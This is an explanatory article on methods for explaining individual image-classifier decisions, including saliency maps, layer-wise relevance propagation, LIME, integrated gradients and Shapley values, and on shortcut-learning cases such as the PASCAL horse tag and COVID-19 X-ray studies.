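# Explaining individual decisions of image-recognition networks: methods, limits and use in safety-critical systems

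## How an image classifier reaches a decision, and what would explain it

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and scores each label in a fixed set, such as the names of a thousand everyday objects. It outputs the label with the highest score, without giving a reason. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour comes almost entirely from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Nobody can find the reason for a prediction by reading through the arithmetic, because a single prediction can take millions of multiplications (Christoph Molnar, "Methods Overview", in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, 2025).

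Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to supply the missing reason for a classifier's decision. Ali Abdalla's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition* (The Gradient, 2021) lists three motives: developers want to find faults before they use a classifier on new images, users want reasons to trust it, and laws such as the EU's data protection regulation require some automated decisions to be explainable in human terms.

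### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph reaches the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, for red, green and blue. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020), an interactive teaching tool, shows how a small network processes a photograph of a coffee cup to reach the label "espresso". The network is convolutional, meaning that it mainly works by sliding a small grid of numbers, called a kernel, across the image. At each position the program multiplies every number in the kernel by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products, and adds one more number, the bias. The numbers in the kernels are the network's weights.

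The sums form an activation map, with each sum placed at the position where the program computed it. A kernel with negative weights on its left side and positive weights on its right gives a large sum wherever the image changes from dark to light from left to right, so its activation map marks edges of that kind. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Without a step like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to one big weighted sum. Pooling then shrinks the map, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small block.

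The next layer does the same to the previous layer's activation maps. Early layers detect edges, and later ones respond to more complicated things, such as car headlights. The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 become about 84%, 11% and 4%.

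In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used an early network with five convolutional layers, the first with 64 kernels and the others with 256 each. The fully connected layers that followed, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer, ended in 1,000 logits. They trained the network on 1.2 million photographs, and its top label was wrong for 39.7% of the images in a separate validation set. They examined its decisions using the logit rather than the probability, because the probability of "espresso" can rise merely when the logits of other labels fall.

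Vision transformers, a newer design, use self-attention instead of sliding kernels. A transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, self-attention updates each list with a weighted mixture of the others. The weights of the mixture depend on the image, whereas a kernel stays the same for every image. The final steps are still logits and softmax. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025) observe in *xAI-CV* that some popular explanation methods do not suit transformers because they depend on convolutional activation maps, and that researchers had to devise others.

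### Training and the gradient

Training starts from random weights. For each example, the program computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. It then works backwards through the layers and calculates, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient of the loss. The program nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the procedure over many images.

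The same backward calculation can run on past the first layer to the pixels. The weights now stay fixed, and the result is the gradient of a logit with respect to each pixel: the rate at which the score for "espresso" would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. Simonyan and colleagues put it as an approximation. For images close to a given image, the logit S behaves like a weighted sum of the pixels,

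S(I) ≈ w · I + b,

where I is the image as a list of pixel values and w is the gradient. A pixel with a large entry in w, positive or negative, is one where a small change moves the score a lot.

The gradient of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input changes from negative to positive. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a single ReLU that has a bias of −10. For an input of 9.9, the output and the gradient are both 0. For an input of 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but the gradient is 1. Someone who used the gradient to measure importance would conclude that a change of 0.2 had made an irrelevant input fully important.

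### Good scores from the wrong cue

Training favours any rule that lowers the loss, whether or not anyone intended it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. It did no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned to classify them by location.

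A cue of this kind is a shortcut. It predicts the label in the training data but is not what the classifier was meant to recognise. A convolutional network could not have used location as a shortcut, since it applies the same kernels everywhere, but it can learn others. Geirhos and colleagues cite classifiers that fail on cows away from grassland because they relied on grass to identify cows. The usual test does not detect shortcuts, because developers run it on images held back from the same collection, which contain the same regularities. In the star-and-moon pictures, rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have passed.

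The same goes for the AUC (area under the curve), which medical studies often report. It is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose that two diseased scans get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy scans get 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four ways to pair a diseased scan with a healthy one, three put the diseased scan ahead, so the AUC is 0.75. Because only the order of the scores matters, a classifier that uses a shortcut to put the cases in the right order gets as high an AUC as one that does so by detecting the disease itself. This is a large part of why people want to know what an individual decision rested on.

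### Four questions about one decision

"Why did the classifier give this label?" can mean at least four things: which part of the image held the evidence, what property of that part mattered, what change to the image would have altered the output, and which internal steps produced it. Answering one of these questions often leaves the others unanswered.

The most common way to show where in an image a network found the basis for its decision is a heat map, also called a saliency map. A method gives each part of the image a number, its attribution, which is meant to measure how much that part contributed to the output, and a program draws the numbers over the image as colour. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, computed a heat map for a photograph that a network had labelled "Northern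 Flicker", a North American woodpecker. The colour fell mostly on the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. The map could not show whether the stripe's colour or its shape had mattered, or how much the feathers had contributed. In heat maps for bird photographs, the colour almost always fell on the head or upper body, whatever the species.

Their example with faces shows the difference between place and property more clearly. A network that estimates age sorted three faces into three age groups, and all three heat maps marked the eye region. The researchers interpreted the network's internal features (patterns to which its units respond) and concluded that large irises and round eyes mattered for the child, more visible white of the eye for the young adult, and heavy wrinkles for the person over 60. An answer to "what property" has to name a concept like these. For the woodpecker,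 the same analysis gave most weight to the dotted texture of the plumage, which the heat map had hardly suggested. However, the researchers named these concepts themselves. They looked at the image regions for which an internal feature mattered most and described what the regions had in common, which they acknowledge is subjective.

Altering an image and running the classifier again can show what changes the output. A counterfactual image is a realistic altered version that gets a different output from the same classifier. In the stars and moons example, a heat map for a star at the top right would presumably mark the star whether the rule was about shape or location, since the same pixels show both. Moving the star would distinguish the two rules. However, a counterfactual image shows only that one change was enough to alter the output, and several quite different changes may each be enough.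 The method also depends on the alteration having changed only what it was supposed to change.

An account of internal steps describes what happens inside the network. For a photograph labelled "Bee Eater", Achtibat and colleagues traced a late-layer feature they had named "animal on branch" back to features in earlier layers, some for horizontal pieces of wood and others for colourful feathers. The trace applies only to that photograph, because another image could activate the same late feature by a different path.

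### One decision or a whole model, afterwards or built in

All four questions concern a single output. Molnar calls methods for answering them local, and methods that describe a model's general behaviour global. Simonyan and colleagues used one of each on the same network. Their saliency map is local because it is computed for one photograph. For the global method, they started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels until the logit for a chosen label was high. The result is a composite picture of what the network associates with that label, such as "dog", but it doesn't explain why the network labelled any particular photograph a dog. Similarly, a global study might show that a classifier has a feature for grass without showing whether grass affected its decision to label a particular photograph a cow.

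Explanations can also be either post hoc or built in. A post hoc explanation is made for a finished network that was not designed to provide one. A built-in explanation is a step in computing the output. Molnar's example is a classifier that finds the stored images most similar to the input and returns their most common label. Those images are a complete explanation of the output because the classifier used nothing else to produce it.

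Some researchers argue that this is a strong reason to prefer built-in explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that the claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs testing like any other. In language processing, many people had assumed that attention weights, the mixing weights of self-attention and related mechanisms, showed which words mattered, but later experiments cast doubt on this. Nguyen and colleagues report a similar problem in vision, where networks designed to identify human-named concepts and derive a label from them have sometimes relied on shortcuts and ignored the concepts.

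### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computed, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the two must be kept separate, using the example of an imaginary system that classifies texts and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random meaningful words when its classification is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon do better with these explanations than without them because highlighted punctuation alerts them to an error, even though every explanation is false. A study in which people make better decisions with heat maps is therefore not evidence that the heat maps are faithful.

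A person also cannot tell whether an explanation is correct just by looking at it. People who need the explanation do not know how the network reached its output, so they can only compare it with how a human would have done the task. In *Saliency Maps*, another chapter of his textbook, Molnar tries several methods on a photograph of a dog beside a book, which a well-known network labelled "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. Two of the maps marked the dog and some of the area around the book. A third marked only the area of the book and is clearly the least plausible. That map may have been wrong, or the book may really have affected the score. We cannot tell which from the picture alone, because there is no known correct explanation to compare it with.

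Researchers rely on indirect tests, such as erasing the parts that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because such tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will be faithful for every input. They suggest measuring how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or kind of input, which seems more useful to know.

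### Dividing a score among the inputs

When a model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, it is easy to divide the score faithfully among them. For example, if the score is 2a − b + 0.5c, with a = 1, b = 1 and c = 2, each input contributes its value times its weight. The contributions are 2, −1 and 1, which add up to the score of 2. Setting any input to zero removes exactly that input's contribution from the score, regardless of the order in which inputs are removed.

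Even this division assumes that zero means "absent". An attribution is measured against a reference input called the baseline, which for images is often a black picture. If the baseline value of c were 2 instead of 0, c would not differ from it and would get no credit. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and want studies to report the baseline along with the heat map.

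Now put a single ReLU in the way. Consider a unit with two inputs,

f = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1),

at the point where both inputs are 1. The sum inside is 1, so the output is 1. Remove x1 by setting it to 0, and the sum inside becomes 0, and so does the output. Removing x2 instead has the same effect. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, write the removal score of an input as the output with everything present minus the output with that input missing. Here it is 1 − 0 = 1 for each. Removal credits each input with the whole output, and the credits add up to 2 when there is only 1 to share out.

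Covert and colleagues discuss a property from game theory called efficiency, which says the credits should add up to the difference between the output with all inputs and the output with none. The unit outputs 1 with both inputs present and ReLU(−1) = 0 with both set to 0, so the credits should total 1. The credits for the weighted sum met this condition automatically, but here removing one input at a time gives credits that total 2. Starting from nothing and adding one input at a time gives a total that is too low, because either input alone gives ReLU(0) = 0 and so gets a credit of 0.

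Each removal score correctly describes what happens when that input is removed. But the output depends on the two inputs together, and a single number per input cannot show that one input matters only when the other is present. Jacovi and Goldberg list the independence of contributions among the assumptions behind heat maps, without endorsing it. Even a unit with two inputs and one ReLU can violate this assumption.

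Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose output is 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. When both inputs are 1, removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so a method that removes inputs one at a time gives each a credit of zero, even though removing both would reduce the output to 0. Photographs can likewise contain two patterns that are each enough to produce the classifier's output. Abdalla divided a picture of a Doberman into nine squares and blacked out one at a time. Covering the top centre square caused the largest drop in the classifier's confidence, from 95% to 67%. He notes that with many smaller squares, covering any single one may barely change the output, because the procedure does not account for how regions depend on one another.

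## A horse classifier that read a caption, and a wolf classifier that saw snow

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. Its 20 labels include "horse", "boat" and "aeroplane". About a fifth of the horse photographs have a small copyright tag near the bottom edge because they come from the same horse-themed website. Apparently nobody had noticed the tags until heat maps revealed them. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes what followed.

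The horse classifier used Fisher vectors rather than a neural network. This older technique summarises the small local patterns in an image as one long list of numbers and computes a score from the list. The researchers compared the classifier with a neural network on average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the real horse pictures above the others. The two were almost equal on horses, at 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network. The gap was much wider over all 20 labels, at 60.0% against 72.1%.

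For the same horse photograph, the network's heat map marked the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's marked mainly the lower left corner, where the tag was. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse. Across the test set, it also recognised a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones.

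The edits are better evidence than the heat map because they directly test the effect on the output, though the map was needed to identify what to edit. Lapuschkin and colleagues call this kind of behaviour a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The same classifier recognised boats mostly by the water in the lower half of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane".

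### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). LRP starts with the score for one label and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it among the units in each layer. The amount that reaches a unit is its relevance, R.

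Suppose that unit i has output a_i and that the connection from it to unit k in the next layer has weight w_ik. During classification, unit i adds z_ik = a_i · w_ik to the sum inside unit k. On the way back, unit i receives a share of unit k's relevance in proportion to that contribution:

R_i←k = R_k · z_ik / Σ_h z_hk,

where the sum runs over everything that feeds into unit k. A unit that feeds several later units adds up the shares it gets from all of them.

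The fractions for each unit k add up to 1, so the total relevance is the same in every layer, and the relevances of the pixels add up to the original score. This property is called conservation. A share can be negative, which means that the input counted against the result.

The unit from the previous section, f = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, so LRP has a relevance of 1 to distribute. The inputs contribute 1 each and the bias contributes −1, which makes a sum of 1. Dividing each contribution by that sum gives each input a relevance of 1 and the bias a relevance of −1, for a total of 1. Removing one input at a time also credited each input with 1, but the total was 2. LRP's total matches the output because it assigns the difference to the bias. A heat map shows only pixels, so it would leave out the bias and show the two inputs, whose relevances still add up to 2.

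This result depends on treating the bias as a separate contributor. In an example with a linear classifier, Bach and colleagues split the bias equally among the inputs, which here would leave each input with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Both answers satisfy conservation. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that conservation does not determine a unique or even a meaningful answer. They give a rule that conserves relevance but gives every input the same sign as the output, so no pixel could count against a label the classifier had chosen.

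The basic rule also breaks down when the contributions nearly cancel. If they are 5 and −4.99, their sum is 0.01, and a relevance of 1 turns into shares of 500 and −499. The epsilon variant prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero:

R_i←k = R_k · z_ik / (Σ_h z_hk + ε · sign(Σ_h z_hk)).

With ε = 0.1, the shares shrink to about 45.5 and −45.4, but conservation no longer holds, since they add up to only 0.09. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, used ε = 1 in the last layer of its networks. On our two-input unit, that setting would give 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and half of the relevance would disappear.

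Lapuschkin and colleagues used different rules to produce the heat maps for their two classifiers. For the Fisher vectors, one step spread the relevance of each local pattern evenly over the patch of pixels it came from, which made those heat maps coarser. We therefore can't use the difference in sharpness between the two maps to judge how precisely either classifier located the horse.

### From single heat maps to a finding about the model

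Looking through thousands of heat maps is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups. SpRAy computes a heat map for every test image with a given label, shrinks each map to a grid of 20 by 20 numbers, and links it to the few maps most similar to it.

To count the groups, the program builds a table W that has a 1 wherever two maps are linked and a 0 elsewhere. It subtracts W from a second table, D, whose diagonal holds each map's number of links. The eigenvalues of D − W, which are numbers calculated from the table, show how the maps cluster. One eigenvalue is exactly zero for every group with no links to the rest, and one is close to zero for every group with only weak links to the rest. Four small eigenvalues followed by a jump suggest four groups. The researchers used a rescaled version of D − W so that they could compare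 labels with different numbers of images. A person then looks at the groups and decides what the maps in each one have in common.

SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's heat maps for the label "horse" into four groups. In one, the relevance lay on a horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other show-jumping surroundings. In the other two it lay on the copyright tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. The tag probably formed two groups because SpRAy compares maps position by position. If so, it could easily miss a shortcut that appears in a different place in every image. Sorting the photographs produced only one dense group, and so did sorting the network's heat maps, which suggests that the four groups reflected the classifier's behaviour and not just the pictures.

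SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network, which had looked sound until then. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly blue sky, and the network had learned to treat it as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers had already looked through heat maps for all 20 labels without noticing the problem. When they changed the method of padding, the network's output changed strongly.

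### LIME and the snow

LRP needs access to a model's internal calculations. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs only its outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to approximate any classifier, in the neighbourhood of one image, by a simple weighted sum. For an image, it works like this:

1. Divide the image into segments, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels.
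2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random selection of segments turned grey. Write down each copy as a list of ones and zeros, with 1 for a segment that is still visible and 0 for a grey one.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the label in question.
4. Give each copy a weight, π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original image. Copies close to the original count most, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
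5. Select a small number of segments that predict the recorded probabilities well. Then fit a weighted sum g of their ones and zeros to the classifier's outputs f, by making the total of π · (f − g)² over all copies as small as possible.

The fitted weight of each segment is its attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues usually showed only the segments with positive weights and greyed out the rest. They needed about ten minutes to explain one output of Inception, a large Google network.

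The two-input unit has only four on/off combinations. Its output is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 in the other three cases. If all four cases count equally, the best fit is

g = 0.5 · x1 + 0.5 · x2 − 0.25.

Each input gets 0.5, but the fit is wrong by 0.25 in every case. For example, it gives 0.75 when both inputs are on and the unit gives 1, and −0.25 when both are off and the unit gives 0. If a case instead counts half as much for each input that is off, each input gets about 0.67. As the weight of the more distant cases shrinks towards zero, the attributions approach 1 and 1 with an intercept of −1, the same numbers LRP gave. LIME's attributions for the same unit at the same point can therefore be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, depending on σ.

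Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum may not be faithful if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the image, and suggest reporting how well the sum fits. They also point out that on/off segments cannot express some reasons. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no single segment is responsible for the label.

Their best-known experiment used a deliberately bad classifier. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of Inception. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

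The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of them correct. The classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky with snow for a wolf. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

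| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the test was easy. Almost half of the students had already thought of the snow, presumably because both mistakes suggested it. The experiment also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the improvement.

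### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help people detect a spurious signal when they do not know what to look for. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays sorted by age group, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. For some classifiers, they added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to every training image of one class. To confirm that a classifier relied on the signal, they added it to images that the classifier had put in other classes and required more than 85% of them to switch to the class with the signal. For the normal classifiers used as a comparison, the figure had to be below 10%.

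They then tested four kinds of gradient-based heat map, which did not include LRP or LIME. They compared maps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. When a classifier relied on the tag and the hand X-ray contained it, the heat maps resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag, with scores of 0.65 to 0.81. For background blur, the corresponding scores were only 0.13 to 0.21.

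The maps also produced false alarms. On tagged hand X-rays, even the maps of normal classifiers resembled the ideal tag map, with similarity scores of 0.46 to 0.61. Because a heat map can mark a tag that the classifier does not use, the edited horse and car pictures are even more important as evidence for the PASCAL finding.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of tag-reliant and normal classifiers on X-rays without tags, to imitate a user who has never seen the tag. They reasoned that the user would get no warning if the maps were very similar, and concluded that the methods did not reveal the shortcut. The scores support this conclusion less clearly than one might expect. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so the maps did differ. But a user with only one classifier has nothing to compare its maps with, and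 no map can mark a tag that isn't in the image.

Their experiment with 200 people is more direct evidence. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, and only one group knew that it might rely on an irrelevant signal. Some participants saw heat maps, some saw the training images that had most influenced the output, and some saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a label's score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. A control group saw only the classifier's outputs.

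Among people who had not been warned, the median rating for a classifier that relied on a signal was 4 in the control group and 3 with each type of explanation. The explanations seem to have made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among those who had been warned, only the TCAV users rejected it, with a median of 2. But TCAV can test for the concept "hospital tag" only if somebody thinks of it first. In the X-ray experiments, TCAV scores for ordinary parts of the hand did not reveal that a classifier was using the tag.

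The aeroplane padding shows that heat maps can sometimes reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. The padding was present in the images under inspection, and SpRAy grouped similar maps so that a person could see the pattern, which was help that Adebayo and colleagues' participants did not have. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a common score for comparing them. Another approach is to search the data instead of the model, as a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical datasets, according to ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*.

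### Models trained without labels

Many developers now start with a large network that someone else trained without labels, and train only a small classifier on top of it. The large network turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation. CLIP, for example, learned its representations by matching images from the internet with their captions. SimCLR learned by giving similar representations to differently cropped and coloured copies of the same photograph. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts in these networks before any classifier had been added.

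Because there was no label to explain, the researchers used their method, BiLRP, to explain why a network treated two images as similar. The network represents each image as a list of numbers, and the similarity is found by multiplying matching numbers from the two lists and adding the products. BiLRP applies LRP to each number in both lists and multiplies the results, which gives an attribution to every pair of patches, one from each image.

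The similarity CLIP computed between two pictures of garbage trucks depended partly on a logo printed in the lower left corner, much as the horse classifier depended on a caption. The researchers trained a classifier for eight kinds of truck on CLIP's representations, then added the logo to every test image. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. When they removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, accuracy on the logo images rose to 85.0%. SimCLR lost almost no accuracy when the logo was added, so the fault was specific to CLIP. A related medical model also matched chest X-rays by the text printed on them.

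SimCLR had a different problem. For photographs of fish with people in them, its similarities depended on the people and hardly at all on the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to the cropping, because a person in the middle of a photograph is enough to recognise two crops as parts of the same picture. On fish photographs that all contained people, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6%. But an ordinary network trained with labels also lost two percentage points on these photographs, so they may have been harder, which would explain some of the drop.

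Kauffmann and colleagues also examined programs that look for defects in factory products and are trained only on faultless examples. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found that every detector it studied was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. One detector in the newer study measures the pixel-by-pixel distance between an image and the most similar faultless ones. Its heat maps mostly marked the real defects, but they also placed some relevance on the background for no visible reason. The researchers then rewrote each image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and used LRP to assign relevance to each wave. The unexplained relevance came mainly from very fine patterns.

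That suggested testing the detector on images shrunk with a smoother method, which removes fine patterns and, if anything, improves the picture. The share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Slightly blurring every image before it reached the detector almost entirely reversed the increase. Like the blurred backgrounds in Adebayo and colleagues' study, this kind of shortcut has no particular location, so an ordinary heat map could give only a hint of it.

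BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work, warns that a flaw in a shared network can spread to every specialised model built on it. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore recommend repairing the shared network, as they did with CLIP, so that the developers of each new classifier don't have to find and fix the same fault.

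## X-ray classifiers: shortcuts that were found, and a signal that was not located

When a network's score has levelled off, the gradient is a poor guide to which inputs mattered. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit even though the output depends only on x. The paper's method, integrated gradients, avoids this by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. Researchers later used a version of it on networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

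### From the baseline to the image

Integrated gradients mixes a baseline x′, such as a black picture, with the image x in gradually changing proportions. The mixture is x′ + α(x − x′), where α runs from 0 (only the baseline) to 1 (only the image). With a black baseline, the image fades in from darkness. The attribution of pixel i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα,

where f is the score. The integral is the pixel's average gradient during the fade, and the factor in front of it is the total change in the pixel's value. A program approximates the integral by averaging over 20 to 300 mixtures.

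During one small step of the fade, each pixel changes the score by its own small change times its gradient. Adding this up over all pixels gives the change in the score for that step, and adding up the steps gives the whole change from baseline to image:

Σ_i IG_i(x) = f(x) − f(x′).

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, which is the same requirement as efficiency in game theory. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and the input changes by 2, so x gets a credit of 1, which is the whole output.

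In the two-input unit f = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), both inputs are 1 and the baseline is zero. Along the path both inputs equal α, so the sum inside the ReLU is 2α − 1. The sum is negative until α reaches 0.5, so both gradients are 0 up to that point and 1 after it. Each gradient averages 0.5 over the path, which gives each input a credit of 0.5, and the credits add up to the output of 1. LRP gave each input 1 and the bias −1, and LIME gave values from 0.5 to 1.

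Sundararajan and colleagues defend their method with axioms because they could not find an experiment that would show whether an attribution is correct. If erasing the marked pixels changes the score in an unexpected way, the attribution may be wrong, the network may be behaving badly, or the erased image may be unlike anything in the training data. Under one axiom, two networks that compute the same function must get the same attributions, a requirement LRP can violate. Under another, an input the function ignores must get zero attribution. Many paths from baseline to image satisfy these axioms, but the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two interchangeable inputs with equal values.

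### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

The Shapley value, an older idea from game theory, is calculated by switching the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time. Each input is credited with the change in output when it is switched, averaged over every possible order. In the two-input unit, switching the first input changes nothing, and switching the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each input goes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.5, as with integrated gradients.

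Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not always give the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2), with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x1 and nothing to x2, because x1 is the smaller input all along the straight path from the baseline. Shapley values attribute 0.5 to each, because the minimum stays at 0 until both inputs have moved from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer to the other seems "somewhat subjective". The zero for x2 is odd in one respect, since setting x2 to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

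Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for images. A 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 inputs, and adding them in even one order would take 10,000 runs of the network. SHAP, a widely used family of tools that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced, therefore estimates the values, for example from a sample of combinations. Many of these combinations are part image and part baseline, and may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

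Both methods also depend on the baseline. These are the integrated gradients of the two-input unit, still with both inputs at 1:

| Baseline (x1, x2) | Credit of x1 | Credit of x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Every row satisfies completeness. In the last row, the unit outputs 3 at the baseline, so the inputs appear to have lowered the score. With a black baseline, black pixels always get zero attribution, which is a problem for X-rays, where air looks dark.

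Expected gradients replaces the single baseline with a collection of images and averages the integrated gradients over baselines drawn from it. If half of the baselines for the two-input unit were (0, 0) and half were (0, 1), x1 would get 0.75 and x2 0.25. The credits add up to the output minus the average output for the baselines. Someone still has to choose the collection. Sarpong and Commey point out that the methods in this family all preserve completeness and differ in their path and baseline, so checking the total cannot show which baseline was appropriate.

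### COVID-19 X-rays from two sources

Early in the pandemic, many developers reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. X-rays of patients with the disease were scarce, and developers often took all of them from one source and all the X-rays without COVID-19 from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) suspected in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that such networks had learned to recognise the source. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, developers usually published instructions rather than trained networks, so the researchers built a representative model, then made and audited hundreds of variations.

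They assembled two datasets. The mixed dataset copied common practice. Its positive images were 408 X-rays that other researchers had collected from scientific publications and websites, and its negative images were 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital. The Valencia dataset was meant to be safer, because everything came from one region of Spain. It had 1,596 positive images from a regional hospital system and 96,270 negative ones from one hospital. The researchers trained networks on each dataset, then tested them on held-out images from the same dataset and on images from the other one. DeGrave and colleagues give these results in their preprint:

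| Training data | AUC, same dataset | AUC, other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Measured from that baseline, the networks trained on the mixed dataset lost about half of their advantage when tested on images from new hospitals. Those trained on the Valencia dataset lost about 60%, so collecting images from one region did not help.

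A drop like this doesn't prove that a network used a shortcut. X-rays in publications may show unusually clear signs of disease, while many of the Valencia patients had only a positive laboratory test. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Valencia images so that an X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, both after this change and when they used simpler networks, which they had thought might be less prone to learning irrelevant details.

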